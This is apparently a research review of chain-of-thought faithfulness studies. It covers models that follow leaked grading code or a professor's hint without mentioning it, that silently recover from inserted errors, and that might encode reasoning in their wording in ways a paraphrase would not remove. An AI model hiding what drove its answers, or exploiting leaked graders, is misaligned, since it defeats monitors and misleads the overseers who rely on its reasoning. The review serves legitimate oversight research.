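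Anthropic was partly right, in that newer Claude models followed hints less often than the older ones Chen and colleagues tested, and Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever adopted a user's wrong opinion. But when a black square marked a wrong option, Sonnet 4.5 chose that option on 24% of the eligible questions, and leaked grading code influenced it far more than any other wrong hint. Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often. The GPT-5.6 models and the newest Gemini Flash models followed them about as often as Fable 5, or more often.

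Every model followed correct hints more often than wrong ones but acknowledged them less often. The median gap in acknowledgement was about 34 percentage points.

Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design. A hint can only cause a switch if it points away from the model's first answer, so a correct hint counts only on questions that the model first got wrong. On a second attempt without any hint, Sonnet 4.5 got about 15% of such questions right, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. Some of the switches that the experiment attributes to a correct hint would therefore have happened without it.

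Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, then switches to the right answer on 50 of them after a correct hint, and 20 of those 50 chains of thought mention the hint. The raw rate of mentioning the hint is 40%. If the model would have got 15 of the 50 right on a second attempt without the hint, the hint caused only 35 of the switches, and the rate becomes 20 / 35, or 57%. The correction for chance doesn't solve this problem because it estimates chance switches from switches to other wrong options, and second attempts land disproportionately on the right one.

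To deal with this, the replication included five attempts at each question without a hint and excluded any question the model ever got right. This removed about 41% of the questions, and the median gap shrank from 34 points to 19. The filter isn't perfect, since a question the model solves one time in ten still has a 59% chance of being kept. In a separate check, a chain only had to mention the hint, not rely on it, and the gap was 21 points. Applying both changes together might shrink the gap further.

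Young cites a separate experiment by Cornish and Rogers that also found this asymmetry. R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2%. This is possibly because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives it a disagreement to write about. A correct hint may help it find a valid argument that doesn't need to mention the hint. If so, experiments that use only wrong hints overestimate how often models report what influenced them.

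The figures for correct hints come from few questions, because most models got only 14 to 63 of the MMLU questions and 11 to 83 of the GPQA questions wrong. The direction of the gap is therefore much more reliable than any single model's rate.

Only a summary of the chain of thought was available for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, while the older GPT-5 did so fairly often. That could be a real decline, or the summaries could have left out the acknowledgements.

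### What counts as acknowledging a hint

One of R1's answers in the replication shows how difficult the judgement can be. The question describes an 87-year-old patient who understands her situation, shows no sign of depression and refuses insulin. The options include letting her refuse and asking a court to appoint a guardian. The prompt also contains grading code that accepts only the guardian option.

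R1's reasoning repeatedly concluded that the patient had the right to refuse. It mentioned the grading code several times and at one point settled on following it, but then returned to its original conclusion. The final reply nevertheless chose the guardian, citing the patient's isolation and the high stakes but not the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had acknowledged the hint, because the reasoning cited the code and independently favoured the other answer. But Claude 3 Opus disagreed, because the reasoning argued against relying on the code.

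Across the whole set of R1's chains, Opus 4.8 found many more acknowledgements than the older judge, Claude 3 Opus. This helps explain why the replication did not reproduce the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported for R1. R1's rate was far higher with Opus 4.8 as the judge, but close to 39% with Claude 3 Opus. The choice of judge cannot explain why R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than in the original study. A comparison of two companies' copies of R1 found no meaningful difference.

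Young's *Lie to Me* reports a similarly high figure. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with wrong hints and found 10,276 answer switches, not counting those caused by rearranged options. R1 cited the hint in 74.8% of its switches, and the other models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. Young's hints were more explicit than the original ones, which may have made them easier to notice and mention.

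A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), scored the same 10,276 chains in different ways. One method searched for phrases that pointed to the hint, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and passed only the chains without such phrases to a panel of three models. It therefore mostly measured whether a chain mentioned the hint. The other method asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer.

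| Hint | Phrase search and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Automated grader | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| All hints | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Of the 2,034 switches after a professor's opinion, 883 passed only the first test and 2 passed only the second. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 often classified their explanations as not giving the professor's view as a reason. Which model ranks best also depends on the test. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 on the first test and seventh on the second.

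The second test is the relevant one for unverbalised biases, because mentioning something does not count as citing it as a reason. A mention alone may still give a monitor grounds for suspicion.

Someone who reads only the final reply would learn much less. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its replies. Young describes this as systematic suppression, but a short reply to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

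*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that 11 models mentioned a misleading hint in only 20.7% of replies. This is much lower than the rates above but isn't comparable with them, because it counts replies whether or not the hint changed the answer. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time, which he takes as a sign that they had chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it after being asked. Models may also simply agree with such a question. When Mehta instructed them in advance to report any hints, they claimed to see one in 68.2% of prompts that contained none.

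### Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful

Researchers would disagree about what an omission proves even if the judges were perfect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats omissions as strong evidence that a chain of thought does not by itself explain an answer. It counts a chain as faithful only if the reasoning is sound, the answer depends on that reasoning, and the chain discloses all the relevant causes. In one of its examples, a prompt about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm includes a false note that these lengths add up to 32. A model that copies the 32 without citing the note gives a misleading account of where its answer came from.

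The hint experiments support Barez and colleagues' recommendation not to trust a chain of thought without further checks, since a reader who sees one chain cannot tell what is missing. But Barez and colleagues also write that models "almost never admitted the hint's influence". The same passage gives rates of 25% and 39%, which are low but well above "almost never", and later studies with wrong hints found higher rates. Their first condition for faithfulness also requires correctness, although the two are separate.

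Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and a short text can't describe all of it. They tested this mainly on three small models, using a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares as hints. By the usual measure, the chains were unfaithful for about 80% or more of the switched answers.

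They first replaced each of these chains with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the share reached 72% in the black-squares setting but was zero on one set of questions in the metadata setting. A changed answer shows that the chain contributed to the original answer, but the chain may still leave out what biased that answer.

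Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They generated 128 chains per question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would cite the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, this probability reached about 90% with 16 chains when the hint was the professor's opinion, but hardly rose for the metadata or black squares hints. They argue that random variation would have produced similar growth for every hint, so the difference must show that some omissions are only incomplete reporting.

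This argument fails, because a small difference in the starting rate is enough to produce that pattern. If each chain has a fixed probability p of citing the hint, the probability that at least one of k chains does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On one of the three datasets, Gemma cited the professor in 246 of 1,427 switched answers (17%) and the metadata in 10 of 2,282 (0.4%). A person usually sees only one chain, but with 16, the formula gives a 95% chance of at least one mention for the professor and 7% for the metadata. Random variation alone would therefore make this chance rise much more steeply for the professor than for the metadata as chains are added. The experiment also gave the models more attempts without giving them more room in each chain, so it doesn't show that token limits caused the omissions.

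The third argument is the best supported. Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, "old chain" the one written without the hint, and "new chain" one written with the hint that doesn't mention it:

direct effect = p(hint, old chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new chain) − p(no hint, old chain)

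When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on every dataset. The new chain favoured the hinted answer even with the hint removed from the prompt, so the chains influenced the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already settled on. However, some chains may have stated the answer outright, and Garcia's tests showed that small models often copy a stated answer whatever the steps before it. Part of the indirect effect could come from this copying.

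The judge in these experiments was also poor. On 100 chains that the researchers had labelled themselves, it found only 5 of the 16 that acknowledged the hint and wrongly flagged 9 others as acknowledging it. Its accuracy was 80%, while a judge that always answered no would have scored 84%. The researchers repeated the dot tests using chains that contained no words from the hint and got about the same results, so the judge's errors don't explain them.

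### How a hint can work without appearing in the chain

An indirect effect suggests that the hint changes what the model writes before its answer. On one account, the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to question a doubtful claim. No single step looks strange, so nothing prompts the model to mention the hint. To use invented numbers, suppose a model would choose B 10% of the time without the hint, and ten steps each raise the odds of B by a quarter. The odds grow by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, and the probability of B rises to 51%.

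Researchers tested this account on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. For each question, they took a chain of thought that had followed a professor's wrong opinion without mentioning it. They copied its first few sentences into a prompt that left out the opinion, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer extracts. In general, the more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer.

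This shows that the chain's influence builds up as it goes on, but not that the hint acted by small nudges. A model that settled on B at the start and then argued for it would produce the same rising curve. A chain that reached B by chance might also produce it, because the researchers chose chains that ended at B. A useful comparison would be chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

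Other results from the same work fit the account better. Chains written after a hint contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", which suggests the model questioned itself less. In informal tests, even much stronger models often accepted the flawed reasoning, though they could answer the question correctly without it. If that holds more widely, a monitor can't rely on spotting a bad argument when the chain doesn't mention what prompted it.

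### Hints that need no reasoning

A model can copy a hint such as "the answer is B" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its chain of thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore examines whether the chain contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR recommends treating the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a full account of the model's reasoning.

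METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This agrees with the argument by Emmons and colleagues, described earlier, about tasks that a model can't complete without its chain.

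These findings are compatible with the low rates for simple hints, because the two kinds of experiment test different situations. They are reassuring about complicated misbehaviour that requires a model to plan in writing, but much less so about a preference for one applicant over another. Such a preference can change a decision without any written reasoning about it, as can an answer suggested by a professor.

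## Whether unmentioned influences explain the gains

An applicant's religion can shift a loan decision without appearing in the chain of thought. Wrong demonstrations might seem to work in a similar way, since they can improve a model's answers and the model never explains how. The argument that connects the two findings goes like this:

1. Demonstrations with wrong rationales raise accuracy.
2. Since the rationales are wrong, something other than their validity must be responsible.
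3. The model's chain of thought doesn't mention that something.
4. The gain therefore comes from an unverbalised bias.

Whether wrong rationales raise accuracy depends on the kind of error and the baseline. On text-davinci-002, prompts with invalid reasoning steps kept most of the gain that valid steps give over answer-only prompts, but they did no better than simply asking the model to think step by step. There is therefore no gain over that second baseline to explain.

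Where a gain survives, it may be because a model can still learn from an invalid rationale how to lay out relevant steps in a sensible order.

When a model works in steps because the demonstrations did, its chain of thought doesn't mention this, whether the demonstrations were correct or wrong. Wang and colleagues found that the chains written after valid and invalid rationales looked much the same overall. The omission is therefore weak evidence that wrong demonstrations work through a hidden mechanism, since it would equally suggest that correct ones do.

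The argument therefore supports only the weak conclusion that an unmentioned cause exists. The earlier definition of an unverbalised bias covers this cause, but it is so broad that it would also cover the phrase "Let's think step by step".

An influence can improve a model's reasoning without being a step in it, so the gains don't establish the strong conclusion that the model reaches its answers through reasoning absent from the text. A student may solve more problems in a quiet room, for example, and their proofs can be complete without mentioning the room. A professor's opinion is different, because it favours one answer and can determine the choice in place of the reasons the model gives. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that a model may use several lines of reasoning at once, only one of which involves the hint, and write down another.

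### When a bias can raise accuracy

A bias that pulls a model towards particular answers usually makes it less accurate. Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, that a cue takes over a share *s* of its responses, and that the cue points to the right answer on a share *c* of the questions. If the cue is equally likely to take over right and wrong responses, then:

accuracy with the cue = (1 − s) · a + s · c

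The change in accuracy is s · (c − a), so the cue helps only if it is right more often than the model.

Take multiple-choice questions with four options, right answers spread evenly among them, and a model that is 60% accurate. If a cue sends 30% of its responses to a fixed letter, as demonstrations whose answer is always (A) might, accuracy falls:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 49.5%

If the cue sends the same share of responses to the right answer, accuracy rises:

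0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 72%

A fixed letter can help in the unusual case where it replaces only responses that would have been wrong. It would be right on a quarter of them by luck, and accuracy would rise to 60 + 7.5 = 67.5%. A model might come close to this if it followed the cue only on questions where it would otherwise guess at random.

None of this can explain the result on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number instead of choosing an option. Accuracy rose from 15.4% with bare answers to 39.5% with invalid rationales. Even if a cue had changed only wrong responses, it would have had to supply the right number for at least 28% of them (24.1 / 84.6). The same eight demonstrations preceded all 800 questions, so they could not have indicated a different right answer each time. A bias towards 39, the number of chocolates left in the Leah problem, would help only on the few questions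 whose answer is 39.

The baseline also makes it harder to attribute the gains to unmentioned influences, because the answer-only prompt contained the same questions and nearly the same answers in the same order. Any pattern in those answers would have affected both prompts, so comparing them largely cancels out its effect. This also applies to the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, where a pattern in the answer letters would otherwise be a serious worry.

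So the demonstrations must have changed what the model did with each question. The information it used to pick the right answer came from the question and from its training.

### Hints that contain the answer

An unmentioned influence can greatly raise accuracy when it contains the answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 problems from each of four sets, none of them multiple choice. The three mathematical sets were past AIME competitions, MATH-500, and GSM-Hard, which contains difficult grade-school problems. In the fourth, UniADILR, the models had to identify which of several statements together imply a given conclusion.

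After each problem, the prompt included a hint that gave an answer and said either that it came from a professor or that it was restricted data. The answer was sometimes wrong. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each chain of thought referred to the hint. The table gives the results for the professor's answer as percentages.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, no hint | Accuracy, right hint | Chains that mention it | Accuracy, wrong hint | Chains that mention it |
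|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 17.5 | 47.9 | 4.2 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 67.7 | 74.0 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 78.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 75.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, UniADILR | 34.4 | 54.1 | 17.3 | 33.0 | 40.4 |
| Gemini, AIME | 68.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemini, GSM-Hard | 68.0 | 89.4 | 10.6 | 44.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemini, MATH-500 | 92.5 | 96.7 | 2.2 | 87.7 | 48.1 |
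| Gemini, UniADILR | 41.3 | 77.3 | 35.1 | 34.8 | 46.7 |

The "restricted data" version had an even larger effect on GPT-4o. Its AIME accuracy rose to 70.8% (68 problems right, up from 17), and only 3.1% of its chains (three) mentioned the hint. At least 48 of the additional right answers therefore came from chains that did not mention the hint.

The mention rates cover all replies, including those the hint didn't affect, so they aren't comparable with the rates for switched answers in the previous section. But Gemini's much higher rates for wrong hints fit the earlier finding that models acknowledge correct hints less often.

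Some of the gains are less certain than they look because Marioriyad and colleagues calculated accuracy only from replies in the required format. With the restricted answer as a hint, Gemini's accuracy on AIME rose from 68.5% to 92.5%, but its usable replies fell from 73 to 53. It gave 49 right answers with the hint and 50 without it, so the gain could come entirely from excluding more replies. GPT-4o's gains on AIME don't have this problem, since nearly all of its replies were usable.

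In another version, the professor gave an arithmetic expression instead of a number, such as 13 × 4 − 13 instead of 39. Gemini's chains then mentioned the hint far more often. On MATH-500, for example, the rate rose from 2% to 87% when the expression was correct and had two operators. Only Gemini's mentions of correct expressions exceeded 80% on both GSM-Hard and MATH-500, though the paper states this without limiting it to Gemini. GPT-4o's rates were between 7% and 39%. The increase makes sense if a model has to work out an expression in writing before it can use the result, as METR found with its more complicated clues.

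The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that training on human feedback makes models tend to give answers that would please a professor and avoid disclosing their use of restricted data. The "restricted" hint also included an instruction for a research assistant to remove the line before prompting the model, so a model could have treated the line as text not meant for it.

The experiment shows that the strong conclusion can be true of some gains. Barez and colleagues describe a related case, in which researchers traced the internal computation of a model that had been told the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and wrote an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. But in both experiments the prompt contained an answer to the question the model had to solve, whereas the demonstrations about Leah's chocolates contain answers only to their own questions.

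### Four combinations of chain and answer

Hidden reasoning should leave a trace in how the validity of a chain relates to its answer. There are four combinations:

| Chain of thought | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | The written steps are enough to reach the answer, though the model may also have reached it another way. |
| Valid | Wrong | Something overrode the steps, or the model failed to follow them at the end. |
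| Invalid | Right | The model may have computed the answer outside the text, but luck, memory or a harmless error could also explain it. |
| Invalid | Wrong | The error probably carried through to the answer. |

Wang and colleagues found that when text-davinci-002 was given invalid demonstrations, nearly all of its right answers still came with valid chains. If hidden reasoning explained the gain from these demonstrations, many of the additional right answers should have come with invalid chains.

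A model can write a valid chain to justify an answer it already has, but text-davinci-002 seldom had the answer in advance, since it solved far fewer GSM8K problems when the demonstrations led it to answer immediately. The extra text could in principle have given it time for hidden computation, but other models of that generation gained nothing from filler text. The simplest explanation is that writing out the solution steps enabled it to solve the additional problems.

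Current models sometimes give a right answer with invalid reasoning on very hard questions. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set meant to be difficult for frontier models. They found 130 right answers with no error in the reasoning, 24 right answers with an error, and 83 wrong answers, all with an error. About 16% of the right answers (24 / 154) had flawed reasoning.

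The researchers marked the first false claim in each solution, whether or not the answer depended on it, so the result is not an estimate of how often the models used reasoning they didn't write down. A model could make a false claim about one approach, abandon it, and solve the problem correctly with another. The labels were also hard to assign. Physicists and a panel of language models, working separately, agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases himself.

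*GRACE* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark where models must reason from a supplied text, 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the right answer, compared with 22% (24 / 107) of the flawed physics solutions. "Unfaithful" here means that the text does not support the step, not that the step misrepresents the model's real reasoning. The paper describes one pattern in which the model filled a gap with correct background knowledge, and another in which it partly recognised its mistake and corrected it in a later step. The chain shows what happened in both, so a right answer after a faulty step need not involve anything hidden.

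### Recovering from an error without saying so

The best evidence for computation outside the text comes from models that recover from an error without mentioning it. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) had models solve arithmetic word problems and kept only the correct solutions with valid steps. They then changed a number in the chain of thought, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue.

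In one problem, Josie has 10 acres of grapes and each acre produces 5 tons, but the altered chain uses 7 tons instead. GPT-4 continued with 10 × 5 = 50 and reached the right answer without mentioning the 7. It could get the 5 from the question, so it needed no elaborate hidden reasoning.

In another, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's total from 125 to 123 in both places where it appeared. GPT-4 followed the error when it calculated Daisy's total as 123 + 50 = 173. But when it added up all three amounts, it wrote 125 for Samantha without mentioning the correction and kept 173 for Daisy, so the final answer was wrong.

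Three annotators sorted the recoveries by hand. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation, or gave the correct value immediately after the error. The remaining recoveries had no clear basis in the text. These are the results on GSM8K when the researchers changed a calculated number by up to 3:

| Model | Recovered (%) | Faithfully (%) | Without a clear basis in the text (%) |
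|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 51.8 | 26.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.5 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.2 | 1.1 | 41.1 |

Claude 3 Opus evidently did some arithmetic that it didn't write down, but it may not have done much, since replacing one wrong sum takes only one calculation. GPT-4 seems to have depended on the written text. It recovered from 95% of errors in numbers that it could copy from earlier text, 79% of errors in calculations, and only 26% of calculation errors that appeared twice. If GPT-4 had already worked out the whole answer, repeating the wrong number should have mattered less.

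Yee and colleagues argue that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from distinct mechanisms, because changes to the experiment affected them differently. For example, changing a number by 101 instead of 1 made the error more obvious. On GSM8K, this raised GPT-4's rate of faithful recovery from 51% to 81% and lowered its unfaithful rate from 28% to 17%. With Llama 3, however, the larger error raised both the faithful rate, from 3% to 7%, and the unfaithful rate, from 29% to 72%. This contradicts the statement in the paper's discussion that whatever raised one rate lowered the other. A single mechanism for noticing errors, combined with different habits of reporting them, could also produce these results. When the researchers asked Claude to notice and fix mistakes, its faithful rate on GSM8K rose from 3% to 16%.

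Silent recovery also occurs in reasoning models. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's reasoning. In one case, a model trained on R1's output carried the error through its reasoning to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct answer of $18 in its final reply. Three such models recovered silently on 55% to 78% of the altered GSM8K problems and explicitly corrected the error on less than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it in 43% of cases and recovered silently in 20%.

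The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the answers or had ignored the reasoning and started again. The models still recovered on newly written problems, which makes memorisation unlikely. They also recovered when the researchers hid the question and left them only the faulty reasoning. They could still have solved the problem from scratch, because the reasoning may have restated enough of the question. If the final reply then worked through the sum correctly, it showed the new solution, even though the model never acknowledged the earlier error.

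The evidence from inside the models is stronger. Phan and colleagues averaged the difference between models' internal states after clean reasoning and after faulty reasoning from which the model recovered. When they translated this average difference into words, the closest matches included "Wait" and "Nope". Adding it to the internal states made the models better at finding errors in other solutions, and subtracting it made them worse. So the models probably detect some errors that don't appear in their written reasoning.

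When nobody had inserted an error, the same models rarely reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning and then gave the right answer. They did so on at most 1.9% of GSM8K problems, and on at most 0.5% of problems in every other combination of model and test. Arcuschin and colleagues, who studied contradictory answers about rivers and salt flats, also looked for silent corrections in unedited chains and found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that visible self-correction by reasoning models was strongly associated with recovery, with a difference of 39 percentage points among chains that contained a detected failure.

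A model may notice a sudden false sum more easily than its own mistake. Yee and colleagues did find some natural examples that resembled their artificial ones. Of 74 usable chains in which GPT-4 had reasoned incorrectly, 7 contained a calculation error that carried through, and 6 more contained attempts to skip steps that resembled unfaithful recovery. The sample included only incorrect reasoning, so these counts don't show how common silent recovery is among right answers.

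Task difficulty also matters. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered a step in correct chains of thought by Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and had the model continue from the altered step.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change (%) | Error ignored (%) | Error corrected openly (%) | Error followed to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
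| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The model followed the error more often on tasks where it was less accurate. Differences in the kind of error between the datasets don't explain this pattern, because changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on difficult arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K.

The split between ignoring an error and correcting it is much less reliable. The judging model classified between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as silent, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. A model that ignores an altered step may also still depend on the correct steps before and after it, since by Jia and Mu's definition it continues with the original correct reasoning. This weakens their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks.

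Silent recovery doesn't explain why invalid demonstrations helped text-davinci-002. The model would have had to make errors in its own chains of thought and still reach the right answers without mentioning those errors. But the invalid reasoning was in the demonstrations, which were solutions to other problems, and the model's own chains rarely contained errors when they led to right answers.

### Information hidden in the wording

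A chain of thought could also help a model in a way that its apparent meaning doesn't reveal. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues call this encoded reasoning. The model would store information in its punctuation or word choice and use it when answering. They suggest that training could encourage this if it rewarded right answers but favoured short replies, or if it discouraged the model from stating certain reasons.

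If models routinely hid a code in the wording of their visible steps, the validity of those steps might hardly matter, and it would be less surprising that the steps in the demonstrations didn't have to be valid either. But a thorough rewording should destroy such a code, and accuracy stayed about the same in Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test.

The result is only indirect evidence about wrong demonstrations, because the prompts in that experiment asked for steps without giving worked examples. A direct test would paraphrase the chains of thought that a model writes after seeing valid rationales and after seeing invalid ones. If invalid rationales worked by prompting the model to encode information in its wording, paraphrasing should reduce accuracy more for the chains written after invalid rationales.

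Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that a language model's paraphrase can't reliably remove every kind of encoded content. For instance, a code based on the order of facts might survive a change of wording. If the score stays the same after paraphrasing, encoded reasoning is therefore less likely but still possible.

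Even so, a code is an unlikely explanation for the gains in the 2022 experiments. A model would have to learn both to write the code and to read it, and eight handwritten solutions to arithmetic word problems could hardly teach it that. There is also little for a code to explain, because the visible steps that text-davinci-002 wrote were usually enough to reach its right answers.
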